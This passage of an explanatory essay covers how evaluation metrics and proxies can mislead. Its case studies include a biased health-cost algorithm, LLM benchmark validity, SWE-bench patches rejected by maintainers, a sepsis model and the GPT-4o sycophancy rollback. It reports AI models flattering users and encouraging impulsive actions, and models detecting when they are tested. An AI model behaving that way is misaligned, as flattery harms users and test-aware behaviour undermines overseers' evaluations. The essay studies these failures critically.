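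This changed which model looked best. On the standard metrics, the XGBoost model came first every time. A second version, tuned for the factory's requirements, could have removed 92.5% of the false alarms within the slip limit if the engineers had known the ideal threshold. With a threshold chosen in advance, it often exceeded the limit and averaged only 0.16 on the new metric. Two models based on random forests averaged 0.61 and 0.42, which met the targets, though the results varied widely over ten runs.

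The new metrics followed the factory's requirements because the researchers built them from the same two quantities, so the more useful finding is that the standard metrics often ranked the models differently. Van Calster and colleagues criticise fixed limits such as "at least 90% sensitivity" because they ignore how many false alarms it takes to find each additional case. A 1% limit on slips has the same weakness. It requires 99% recall, so a slip rate of 1.1% counts as a failure even if reaching 1% would mean inspecting thousands more good boards. Assigning a cost to each slip would make that trade-off explicit.

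Pfab and Rothering then tried the two successful models on data from later production. Both still removed more than 40% of the false alarms in most periods, but their average slip rates were between 5% and 15%, far above the limit. The boards and their faults had changed over time, so the results on a random sample of older data did not predict the models' later performance, even though the metric matched the factory's requirements.

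## What if the thing wanted cannot be measured directly?

The methods for weighing errors all assume that somebody eventually learns which answers were wrong. A surgeon finds out whether a tumour was malignant, and an inspector can look at a solder joint again. For many systems, nobody can find out, or finding out takes too long or costs too much. This is the second of Goodfellow and colleagues' two difficulties, and people usually use a proxy to deal with it.

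A hospital that wants to know who needs care has records of what each patient's care cost, and a software company that wants good code has automated tests. Both measures are precise and easy to get, but they help only if they are evidence of who needs care or how good the code is, and somebody has to check that they are.

### Construct validity

Psychologists worked on this problem in the 1950s, because they wanted to test for traits such as personality that nobody can observe directly. Their term for the thing a test is meant to measure is a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about that thing. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, describe several ways to examine it. Four of them are easy to see in an ordinary driving test:

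| Kind of validity | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The tasks cover every important part of the construct | A test held in an empty car park leaves out traffic |
| Predictive | Scores forecast later performance | Drivers with high marks have fewer crashes over the next few years |
| Convergent | Scores agree with other measures of the same thing | The examiner's marks match those of an instructor who has watched the learner for months |
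| Discriminant | Scores do not simply follow measures of something else | Marks depend on driving, and not on how well the learner reads English |

Passing one of these checks isn't enough. For instance, the examiner and the instructor might agree because both mark down nervous drivers, who may still be safe.

### Health costs in place of health needs

A well-known failure of a proxy in a working system comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so they use software to identify the patients who should get them. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely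 used of these tools.

The software used a year of a patient's insurance claims to predict the patient's total medical costs for the following year. It did not use race as an input. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered anyone above the 55th for it. Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, so they could compare the predictions with what happened to patients' health.

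At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. At equal scores, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

The software did its task, predicting costs about equally well for both groups. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, actual costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year than white patients'. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poorer patients can find it harder to travel to a clinic or take time off work. Doctors may treat Black patients differently, and Black patients have less trust in the health system.

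A simplified case shows why better prediction of cost would not have helped. Suppose care costs $2,000 per condition for one group and $1,600 for another, and the programme admits anyone whose costs reach $8,000. People in the first group get in with four conditions, while people in the second need five. Predicting cost perfectly would not close this gap, even though ranking patients by cost within each group also ranks them perfectly by illness, and cost and illness are closely related across everyone.

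To estimate how many people this affected, the researchers simulated a fairer ranking. They replaced the healthiest white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of automatically qualifying patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy. People who see doctors less often may have undiagnosed illnesses, so the count may understate the gap. The laboratory results show a gap in the same direction. Hospitals also assume that the sickest patients gain the most from the programme. They do so because the actual benefit to each patient is much harder to estimate.

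Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores under each model:

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
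| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best at finding what it was trained to predict, but the differences in the first three columns are only a few percentage points. The share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first row to the last, so a developer who looked only at the first three columns might miss how much the choice of target matters.

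Doctors corrected little of this. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and confirmed the result. It calculated that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then replaced the target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. They kept the inputs and the training method the same, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

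Cost had been a reasonable choice in some ways. Saving money was one of the programme's aims, and when the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used tools of this kind, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. The same scores would have suited an insurer planning next year's budget. Construct validity therefore depends on how people use a score, and a score that is valid for budgeting may be a poor guide to who needs a nurse.

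Researchers now treat the case as a standard example of label bias, which arises when a model learns to predict something other than what people want it to predict. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, from 2024, revisits it and examines how the choice of inputs matters as well as the choice of target. Suppose people who live far from a clinic see doctors less. Adding distance to the model would improve its predictions of cost, but it would also lower the scores of remote patients who are just as ill as those nearby.

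Progress beyond this one product has been slower. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, also from 2024, reports that developers had a few checklists but no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking models in use. There are many models to check. In *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*, a 2023 study of opinions across the health sector, one organisation that pays for care reported using algorithms in almost every part of its business, including marketing.

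### What language-model benchmarks measure

Obermeyer and colleagues could compare costs with blood tests. There is no equivalent of a blood test for whether a language model can reason, so people rely on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

Bean and colleagues reviewed how researchers build benchmarks for language models. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and found 2,189 that mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A language model narrowed these to 522, which 29 experts then read. The experts kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

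| Feature | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it is meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Scores at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Reports uncertainty or uses statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Comes with evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |

Of the definitions that papers did give, 47.8% were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has no single accepted meaning. This leaves about 41% of the benchmarks with a widely accepted definition.

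Exact matching, the only scoring method in 40.7% of the benchmarks, is cheap to run and doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. But it can mark "July 7" as wrong because the answer key has "7 July", which penalises a model for its formatting when the benchmark is meant to measure knowledge of history. The shortage of statistics matters because many differences between models' scores are small. If two models answer 200 questions and get 70% and 74% right, each score has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the second model may not be better.

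Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Developers should define what they want to measure, prevent other skills from affecting the score, choose tasks that represent the whole range, and report the limits of any data they reuse. They should also prepare for contamination (test questions appearing in a model's training data), use statistics to compare models, study the errors, and justify the benchmark's validity. The reviewers illustrate the need for representative tasks with AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. The questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score would not measure how well it handles larger ones.

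They also apply their advice to GSM8K, the school mathematics problems that Uesato and colleagues used to compare kinds of feedback. They judge it generally valid for school mathematics. However, models did markedly worse on a new set of similar questions, which suggests that the models had already seen some of the originals. The problems also require reading comprehension, arithmetic and logic, and the benchmark does not measure them separately. A high score is decent evidence that a model can solve such problems but much weaker evidence that it can reason in general.

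The review has its own weaknesses. Two people independently assessed 46 of the papers and agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish outside the main conferences.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested the validity of AI benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, set aside eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, and compared how the other 48 ranked the models. Valid benchmarks for the same ability should produce similar rankings (convergent validity), and benchmarks for different abilities should produce less similar rankings (discriminant validity).

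Capability benchmarks passed the first check but mostly failed the second. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with each other, but agreed about as well with knowledge benchmarks. Safety benchmarks often failed the first check. Many pairs of bias benchmarks, and many pairs of benchmarks for refusing harmful requests, had correlations near or below zero, so a model's rank on one did little to predict its rank on the other.

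Among the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, two benchmarks that both used a language model as the judge tended to rank models similarly. Sharing this scoring method predicted agreement better than sharing a subject did.

BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, appears to measure reasoning ability instead of bias. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might choose John because of a stereotype, or because it reasons badly about what the sentence implies. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to their rankings on other bias benchmarks. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in the reports companies publish with new models. A developer could therefore improve its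 bias score just by training a model that reasons better.

Bias benchmarks may correlate weakly because bias has several distinct parts, rather than because the benchmarks are bad. Reasoning and knowledge scores may correlate strongly because some models are better at nearly everything. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary rise together across schoolchildren of all ages because both increase with age, but shoe size is not a measure of vocabulary.

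For language models, the counterpart of age is largely size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to separate size from ability in scores on 19 tasks. He first used the usual method in social science, which looks for a few hidden factors that could explain why scores rise and fall together. One factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared, and it tended to rise with model size. In his own statistical model, size influences the hidden abilities, and the abilities influence the scores along an S-shaped curve. It also allows for measurement error. The two largest factors then accounted for 41% and 36%.

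This is a more believable picture of several abilities, but the evidence for it is limited. A version with the S-shaped curve but without model size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%, so the split seems to come mostly from the curve. Including size did give better results on statistics that penalise complicated models. Kearns's model predicted scores on a task left out of the analysis with an average error of 1.156, against 1.473 for an earlier method, but a difference of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.64). Developers still have no dependable way to put a single number on a benchmark's validity.

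### Code that passes its tests

Software allows a more direct check, because experts can read the code and judge it. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. An AI agent writes a change to the code, and the change counts as correct if it passes automated tests taken from the project's own solution. Before a project's maintainers merge a change (accept it into the main version), they also want the code to be readable, to fit the rest of the project, and to come with documentation and new tests.

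To compare the two standards, the evaluation organisation METR gave 18 tasks from two large projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet (*Research Update*, 2025). The tasks had taken people 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the hidden tests in 38% of its attempts, with a margin of error of 19 points. The researchers then read 15 of its changes, four of which had passed, and judged none ready to merge. All four passing changes lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing change, about a third of the time for the whole task.

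That was a small study of one model, and the reviewers did not work on the projects. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a larger one. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change.) Four active maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 changes by five models, the newest from September 2025. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and nobody told them which changes were human-written.

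The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, although all of those changes had been accepted before, so their judgement is evidently a noisy measure too. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which would turn a rate of 34% into an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests, and the models' adjusted scores were on average 24 points lower than their automated scores. Maintainers rejected some changes for their style, but others because they broke other code or didn't solve the problem.

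The comparison put the models at a disadvantage because they had a single attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after comments. But it also helped them, because METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the faults, and newer models may well do better.

Tests can also be too strict. Programmers write a project's tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that the company stopped reporting scores on that benchmark in February 2026 because they increasingly reflected how much of it a model had seen in training. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew its support that July after finding that about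 30% of the tasks were broken, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

A newer benchmark, FrontierCode, is meant to score what maintainers want. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, reports in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 maintainers set out what would make a change fit to merge in their own projects. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, each change gets a weighted score against a list of criteria, and failing any essential criterion reduces the score to zero. In October 2026, the highest score on LLM Reference's public leaderboard, *FrontierCode 1.1 Main*, was 54.6 out of 100, for Claude Opus 5.5.

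Even a real decision to merge is only a proxy for good code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines changes that AI agents made to speed up software. Agents edited tests in more than a third of these changes, but only one in nine included a test of performance. In most of the merged changes that had tests, the tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they could not show that the change had made anything faster. Maintainers were no more likely to merge a change with a test than one without. A company that counted merged changes would therefore not know whether its software ran faster.

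### When a proxy is good enough

The main argument for proxies is that people can use them often. Automated tests run quickly and need no reviewer, and engineers can reuse them on every new version. Cognition reports 40 hours of work on each FrontierCode task, or 6,000 hours for a set of 150.

A proxy that costs less per case also allows more precise measurement, because a team can score more cases. If a system succeeds about half the time, scoring 500 of its changes automatically gives a margin of error of about 4 points. If the team can only afford to have experts review 20 changes, the margin is about 22 points, which is too wide to detect most improvements from one version to the next. More data doesn't reduce a proxy's bias, though. If the tests accept code that experts would reject, they will do so at the same rate in 50,000 cases as in 500.

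A biased proxy can still be good for ranking. If it doubles every system's score, the best system still comes first. METR makes this defence of benchmarks, and stresses that it does not want people to stop using them to compare models. Its own data allow a rough check. METR estimated the length of task, in human working time, at which each model succeeds half the time:

| Model | Judged by automated tests | Judged by maintainers |
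|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Both methods put Claude Sonnet 4.5 first, so a team that only wanted the best model could have relied on the tests. But GPT-5 ranked second on the tests and tied for last with maintainers, mostly because they disliked the quality of its code. Of the ten pairs of models, the two methods put six in the same order and three in the opposite order, with one tie. METR warns that these estimates are unstable, so the exact order among the weaker models may not mean much. The tests were clearly a poor measure of the models' absolute abilities, since they overstated the best model's figure about sixfold.

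To find out whether a proxy is good enough, people have to measure the real thing, or something closer to it, on at least a sample of cases and check whether the proxy leads to the same decision. For a team choosing between models, the proxy has to rank them correctly. For a company deciding how many programmers it needs, the proxy also has to get the level right. For a hospital, the proxy has to work near the cut-off for admission and for each group of patients, because a strong overall correlation can hide a gap like the one Obermeyer and colleagues found. Fewer than a third of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review came with a comparison to a more realistic setting, so most have no published evidence of this kind.

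A team can also use the sample to correct the proxy. Suppose an agent writes 500 changes and 300 pass the tests. Maintainers review 50 of the passing ones and accept 25. If they would reject everything that fails the tests, the agent's true success rate is about 30%, with a margin of 9 points. Reviewing 50 changes chosen at random from all 500 would take the maintainers as long but give a margin of 13 points. The assumption about failures needs to be checked too. When METR did so, it found only one problem, among 27 for which maintainers looked at failing changes, where the tests had rejected a valid solution. The correction applies to the systems in the sample, so a team would need to repeat it for a new model or after training a system to pass the tests.

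## Do good scores before release predict good results in use?

A metric can have high construct validity on stored data and agree with expert judgement on test cases, yet still mislead engineers about how the system will perform after release. Engineers compute an offline metric on stored data or test tasks before release, and an online metric from the system's results with real users or in its real environment. Offline metrics are quick and inexpensive, and a bad version of the system does no harm while only engineers are using it.

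One reason is that the cases seen in use differ from those in the test data. In the factory data that Pfab and Rothering used, whole clusters of similar solder joints appeared only in certain periods. Similarly, a model built on one hospital's records may be used on sicker patients at another. Stored data also reflect how people reacted to the system in place at the time. If a travel site has never shown a certain hotel to families, its logs contain no evidence about whether families would book it. People also change their habits in response to a new system; for example, nurses may stop looking at an alarm that is usually false.

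A system can change the data that people later use to judge it. Suppose 100 patients will develop a dangerous illness unless someone treats them early, and a model flags 80 of them. Doctors treat those 80, and half of them never fall ill. The records then show 60 cases, of which the model flagged 40, so its recall appears to be 67% when it was 80%. The 40 patients whom the treatment saved count as false alarms. If engineers retrain the model on these records, it will learn to classify patients like those 40 as safe.

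De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, describe the same loop in public agencies. When a prosecutor's office ranks cases by a model's scores, the scores affect which witnesses staff interview and which evidence they analyse, and so which cases turn out to be strong. De Unánue and Sobrino recommend testing a model on data from a later period than its training data, and judging it after release by how its effects compare with those of the organisation's previous practice.

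A test that lasts a week also cannot show what people will do after a year. Some language models can detect when they are being tested, which makes their behaviour in tests a weaker guide to their behaviour in use.

### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

In sepsis, the body's extreme reaction to an infection damages its organs, and patients do better if treatment starts early. Epic Systems, which supplies records software to more than half of American hospitals, sells a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals were using the first version, released in 2018, although outside researchers had hardly tested it.

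Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues did so in 2021, using the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. In the Michigan records it was 0.63. The researchers set the alarm at a score of 6, which Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* notes was within Epic's recommended range:

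| | Stays with sepsis | Stays without sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alarm | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and doctors would have had to examine about eight patients with alarms to find one with sepsis. It added even less to what doctors already knew, because only 183 of the 843 sepsis patients it found had not received antibiotics promptly. That is one such patient for every 38 stays with an alarm.

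Singh said that Epic had used a different definition of sepsis and that its analysis was not wrong. Epic's developers had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use in different ways, and had dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise and when. It also used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise when a doctor ordered them. That improves the model's results on stored records but does not help the doctor.

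*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version of Epic's sepsis model found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

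Epic released a second version in 2022. Its developers switched to a clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital can now train the model on its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, though more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the first version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. They set each alarm threshold so that the model found 60% of the cases:

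| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

This time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were a fair guide to how well the model ranked patients, but less of a guide to what a hospital would have to do to use it. The threshold that found 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so Michigan would have missed many more cases if it had copied Emory's setting. To catch one case of sepsis in the following 12 hours, staff would have to deal with or silence 21 to 35 alarms. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers had to leave out up to 30% of sepsis cases at a site.

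Doctors could see the alarms during this study, which may have made the alarms look more accurate. Wong and colleagues counted an infection as suspected only if staff ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. If an alarm prompted staff to do both in a doubtful case, the case could be recorded as sepsis and the alarm counted as correct. The rate of recorded sepsis did not change after the hospitals switched versions, so this effect was probably small.

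In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem with a silent test, in which the hospitals calculated the scores but did not show them to anyone treating patients. On 198,494 visits, the second version's AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three established definitions of sepsis they used. They then kept only the predictions made before a doctor first ordered a lactate test, which is a sign that the doctor already suspects sepsis. This lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75 for the definition used to train the model, although the area under the precision-recall curve rose.

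Neither study was designed to test whether the warnings reduce deaths, which requires an experiment where only some patients' doctors get them. Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues published a trial of this kind in 2022, testing a sepsis warning system in an emergency department. Patients in the group with warnings got antibiotics sooner.

### Offline gains and bookings

Such experiments are much easier to run on a website than in a hospital. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns each user to the old version or the new one and compares the two groups. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck is good evidence that the new version caused it.

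*150 successful machine learning models* (Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez, 2019) describes how the travel site Booking.com used these tests on about 150 models. Some predict whether a customer is travelling with family, for example, and others choose which reviews to show. Projects with machine learning tended to bring larger gains than other successful projects. But once a model was in place, making it more accurate often brought no further gain.

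Data Science Central's *Surprise* describes how researchers studied new versions of 23 models. They compared each change in the offline metric with the change in a business result, such as the share of visitors who made a booking, in a randomised test. The correlation was −0.1, so a larger offline gain was no sign of a larger business gain. However, a few dozen comparisons cannot rule out a modest link. Teams also tend to test online only the versions that already look good offline, and the link might have looked stronger if some bad versions had been included.

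Bernardi and colleagues suggest several reasons why a model that scores better before release may not increase bookings. The existing model may already have brought nearly all the bookings it can. The old and new versions may agree about most users, so the change could affect few people. Some customers find very accurate predictions unsettling. Or the new version may increase a proxy such as clicks without increasing bookings. One model learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one a user was looking at. People clicked to compare them, but made fewer bookings because they had so many near-identical choices.

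An accuracy score also leaves out speed, which affects results in use. When Booking.com deliberately slowed its pages by about 30%, the share of visitors who booked fell by about 0.5%. A more accurate model can therefore lose money if it takes longer to answer.

The main drawback of A/B tests is the number of users they need. Suppose 5% of visitors book and a new model would raise this to 5.1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual significance level, the company needs about 750,000 visitors in each group. Booking.com reduces this number by counting only users on whom the two models disagree. If the models disagree on a tenth of visitors, and the whole gain comes from them, their booking rate rises from 5% to 6%. The company then needs only about 8,100 of these users in each group, which it would get from about 81,000 visitors per group.

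Even so, no company can test every variant of every model online, and by 2024 Booking.com had more than 480 models, according to InfoQ (2026). Companies have to compare most variants using offline metrics, which works well in some settings. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?*, studied Amazon's product search. They had online results for 114 pairs of ranking models from interleaving, a method that merges two models' results into a single list for the same user and needs far less traffic than an A/B test. For each of 36 offline metrics, they checked whether the model with the better score was also the one whose results led people to buy more products.

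The best metrics were right for 97% of the pairs with a clear online difference, and for 94% of all pairs. One of these metrics gives credit for each purchased product according to its position j in the list:

credit = 1 / log₂(1 + j)

A purchased product counts as 1 if the model ranked it first, 1/2 if third and 1/3 if seventh. Wang and colleagues also tried replacing actual purchases with an estimated probability of purchase, to correct for people mostly buying what they see first. The metrics that used this estimate were right about the winner in only 66% to 78% of the clear pairs.

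Amazon's offline metrics had three advantages over Booking.com's. The best ones counted purchases, which was also the online measure, and they only had to predict which model would win, not by how much. The researchers also replayed each query soon after a customer made it, so products and prices had little time to change.

Sometimes offline and live results differ because of an engineering fault. At Pinterest, a site where people save and share images, new models for predicting purchases had 20% to 45% less error offline, but in A/B tests they made no difference or did harm, according to daily.dev. The live system lacked some of the information that the models had relied on in training. sysdesign-wiki's *Bridging the Gap* (2026) describes another cause. The models turn each search and each image into a list of numbers and compare the lists, but in the live system the two lists often came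 from different versions of the model. This did little harm to simple models but made the more complex ones noticeably worse. An engineer who tested only on stored data, with matching versions, would have chosen the complex model.

### Early signals and late results

A randomised test still measures only what happens while it is running. Medical researchers have the same problem, and they often use a surrogate outcome, an early measurement that stands in for a later result. Blood pressure, for example, can stand in for strokes. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for when this is safe. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome. The surrogate has to predict the true outcome, and it must also be the case that

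P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

Once someone knows a patient's surrogate result, also knowing which treatment the patient had doesn't help them predict the true outcome. The treatment must affect the true outcome only through the surrogate.

This is much stronger than a correlation. Suppose a video service wants people to renew their subscriptions after a year and uses clicks in the first week as a surrogate. A new recommendation system gets more clicks, partly by choosing videos with misleading titles:

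| | Old system: share of users | Old system: renewals | New system: share of users | New system: renewals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few clicks | 50% | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| Many clicks | 50% | 60% | 70% | 40% |
| All users | 100% | 40% | 100% | 34% |

Under both systems, people who click more are more likely to renew. But renewals fall from 40% to 34% under the new system, because a click on a misleading title is weaker evidence that someone likes the service. From the old data, an analyst would have expected the extra clicks to raise renewals to 48%.

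The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the classic medical example of drugs that improved a surrogate measure, in this case the number of extra heartbeats, but increased deaths. Heart attack survivors were more likely to die if they had frequent extra heartbeats, so doctors widely prescribed drugs that suppressed them. The trial took patients whose extra beats a drug had already suppressed and randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. In the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, published in 1991, 63 of 755 patients on a drug (8.3%) died during an average follow-up of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo (3.5%). The drugs suppressed the extra beats but could also cause fatal disturbances of the heart's rhythm. No amount of data on untreated patients could have revealed this danger, because it came from the treatment.

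Several early signals together may predict a long-term outcome better than one. Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed a method for combining them in *The Surrogate Index* (2019). Analysts fit a model to older records that follow people for years, using several short-term outcomes to predict the long-term one. In a new experiment, they use the model to predict each participant's long-term outcome, and the average difference between the treatment and control groups is the estimated long-term effect. In a Californian job-training experiment, employment in the first year and a half was enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years.

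The method works only if Prentice's condition holds for all the signals together and the old relationship between early and late outcomes still applies. For the video service, adding the share of videos that people watch to the end might account for the misleading titles, but it would not help with a harm that has no early sign. The company could look for such a harm by keeping a small random group on the old system for a year and comparing renewals directly.

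### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

User approval is often used as a stand-in for whether a chatbot helps people. In April 2025 OpenAI relied on it for an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI had to withdraw the update within days because it was sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

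OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before release:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Thumbs up or down, preferences between answers, patterns of use | Users seemed to like the update |
| Conversations with expert testers | Whether the model behaved well in practice | Some testers said its behaviour felt slightly off |
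| Test for sycophancy | | None in the release process |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had not told the testers to look for it, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The company had to choose between good numbers and the impressions of a few experienced people. It chose the numbers and later called this the wrong decision.

The sycophancy probably came from several training changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

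This also helps explain why the A/B test didn't reveal the problem, since it relied partly on the same kind of ratings the company had just added to training. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups will tend to get more of them from test users, whether it has become more helpful or merely more flattering. By Prentice's criterion, approval was a poor surrogate here because flattery raises it without helping users.

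The problem showed up quickly in real use. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat behaviour problems, such as deception or unreliability, as grounds for blocking a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on testers' judgement or imperfect proxies, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an optional early-access phase for users willing to give detailed feedback. Because testers' impressions are sometimes wrong, the company will occasionally hold back a good update under this policy.

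In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This should catch flattery that people tire of. But someone can stay satisfied for years with a chatbot that gives them bad advice, so long-term satisfaction is still a proxy for being helped.

### More code and slightly more software

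Online metrics that count activity can also fail to measure the result people want. There is good recent evidence of this in programming, because AI tools have raised activity there so much.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target for each engineer to double their merged pull requests with the help of AI. Output hardly changed when the company announced the target. It rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with experience, and the company reached its target in the tenth month.

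Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase in pull requests, and the added pull requests were larger and more often contained new features or bug fixes, so developers were not simply inflating the count. But each human reviewer's workload doubled, and within months automated review covered more of the changes than human review did. He and colleagues caution that the number of pull requests is only a proxy for productivity. The tools were also not assigned at random, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

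Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured more stages of the work. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing and managing code, and compared each developer who adopted AI tools with a similar one from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work on their own:

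| Measure | Level after adopting the tools (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A company could therefore report that AI had increased its output by 1,630%, 180% or 30%, depending on which row it chose. Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate how easily AI output can replace human effort at an elasticity of 0.25, which means hardly at all. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights shows the effect:

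output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

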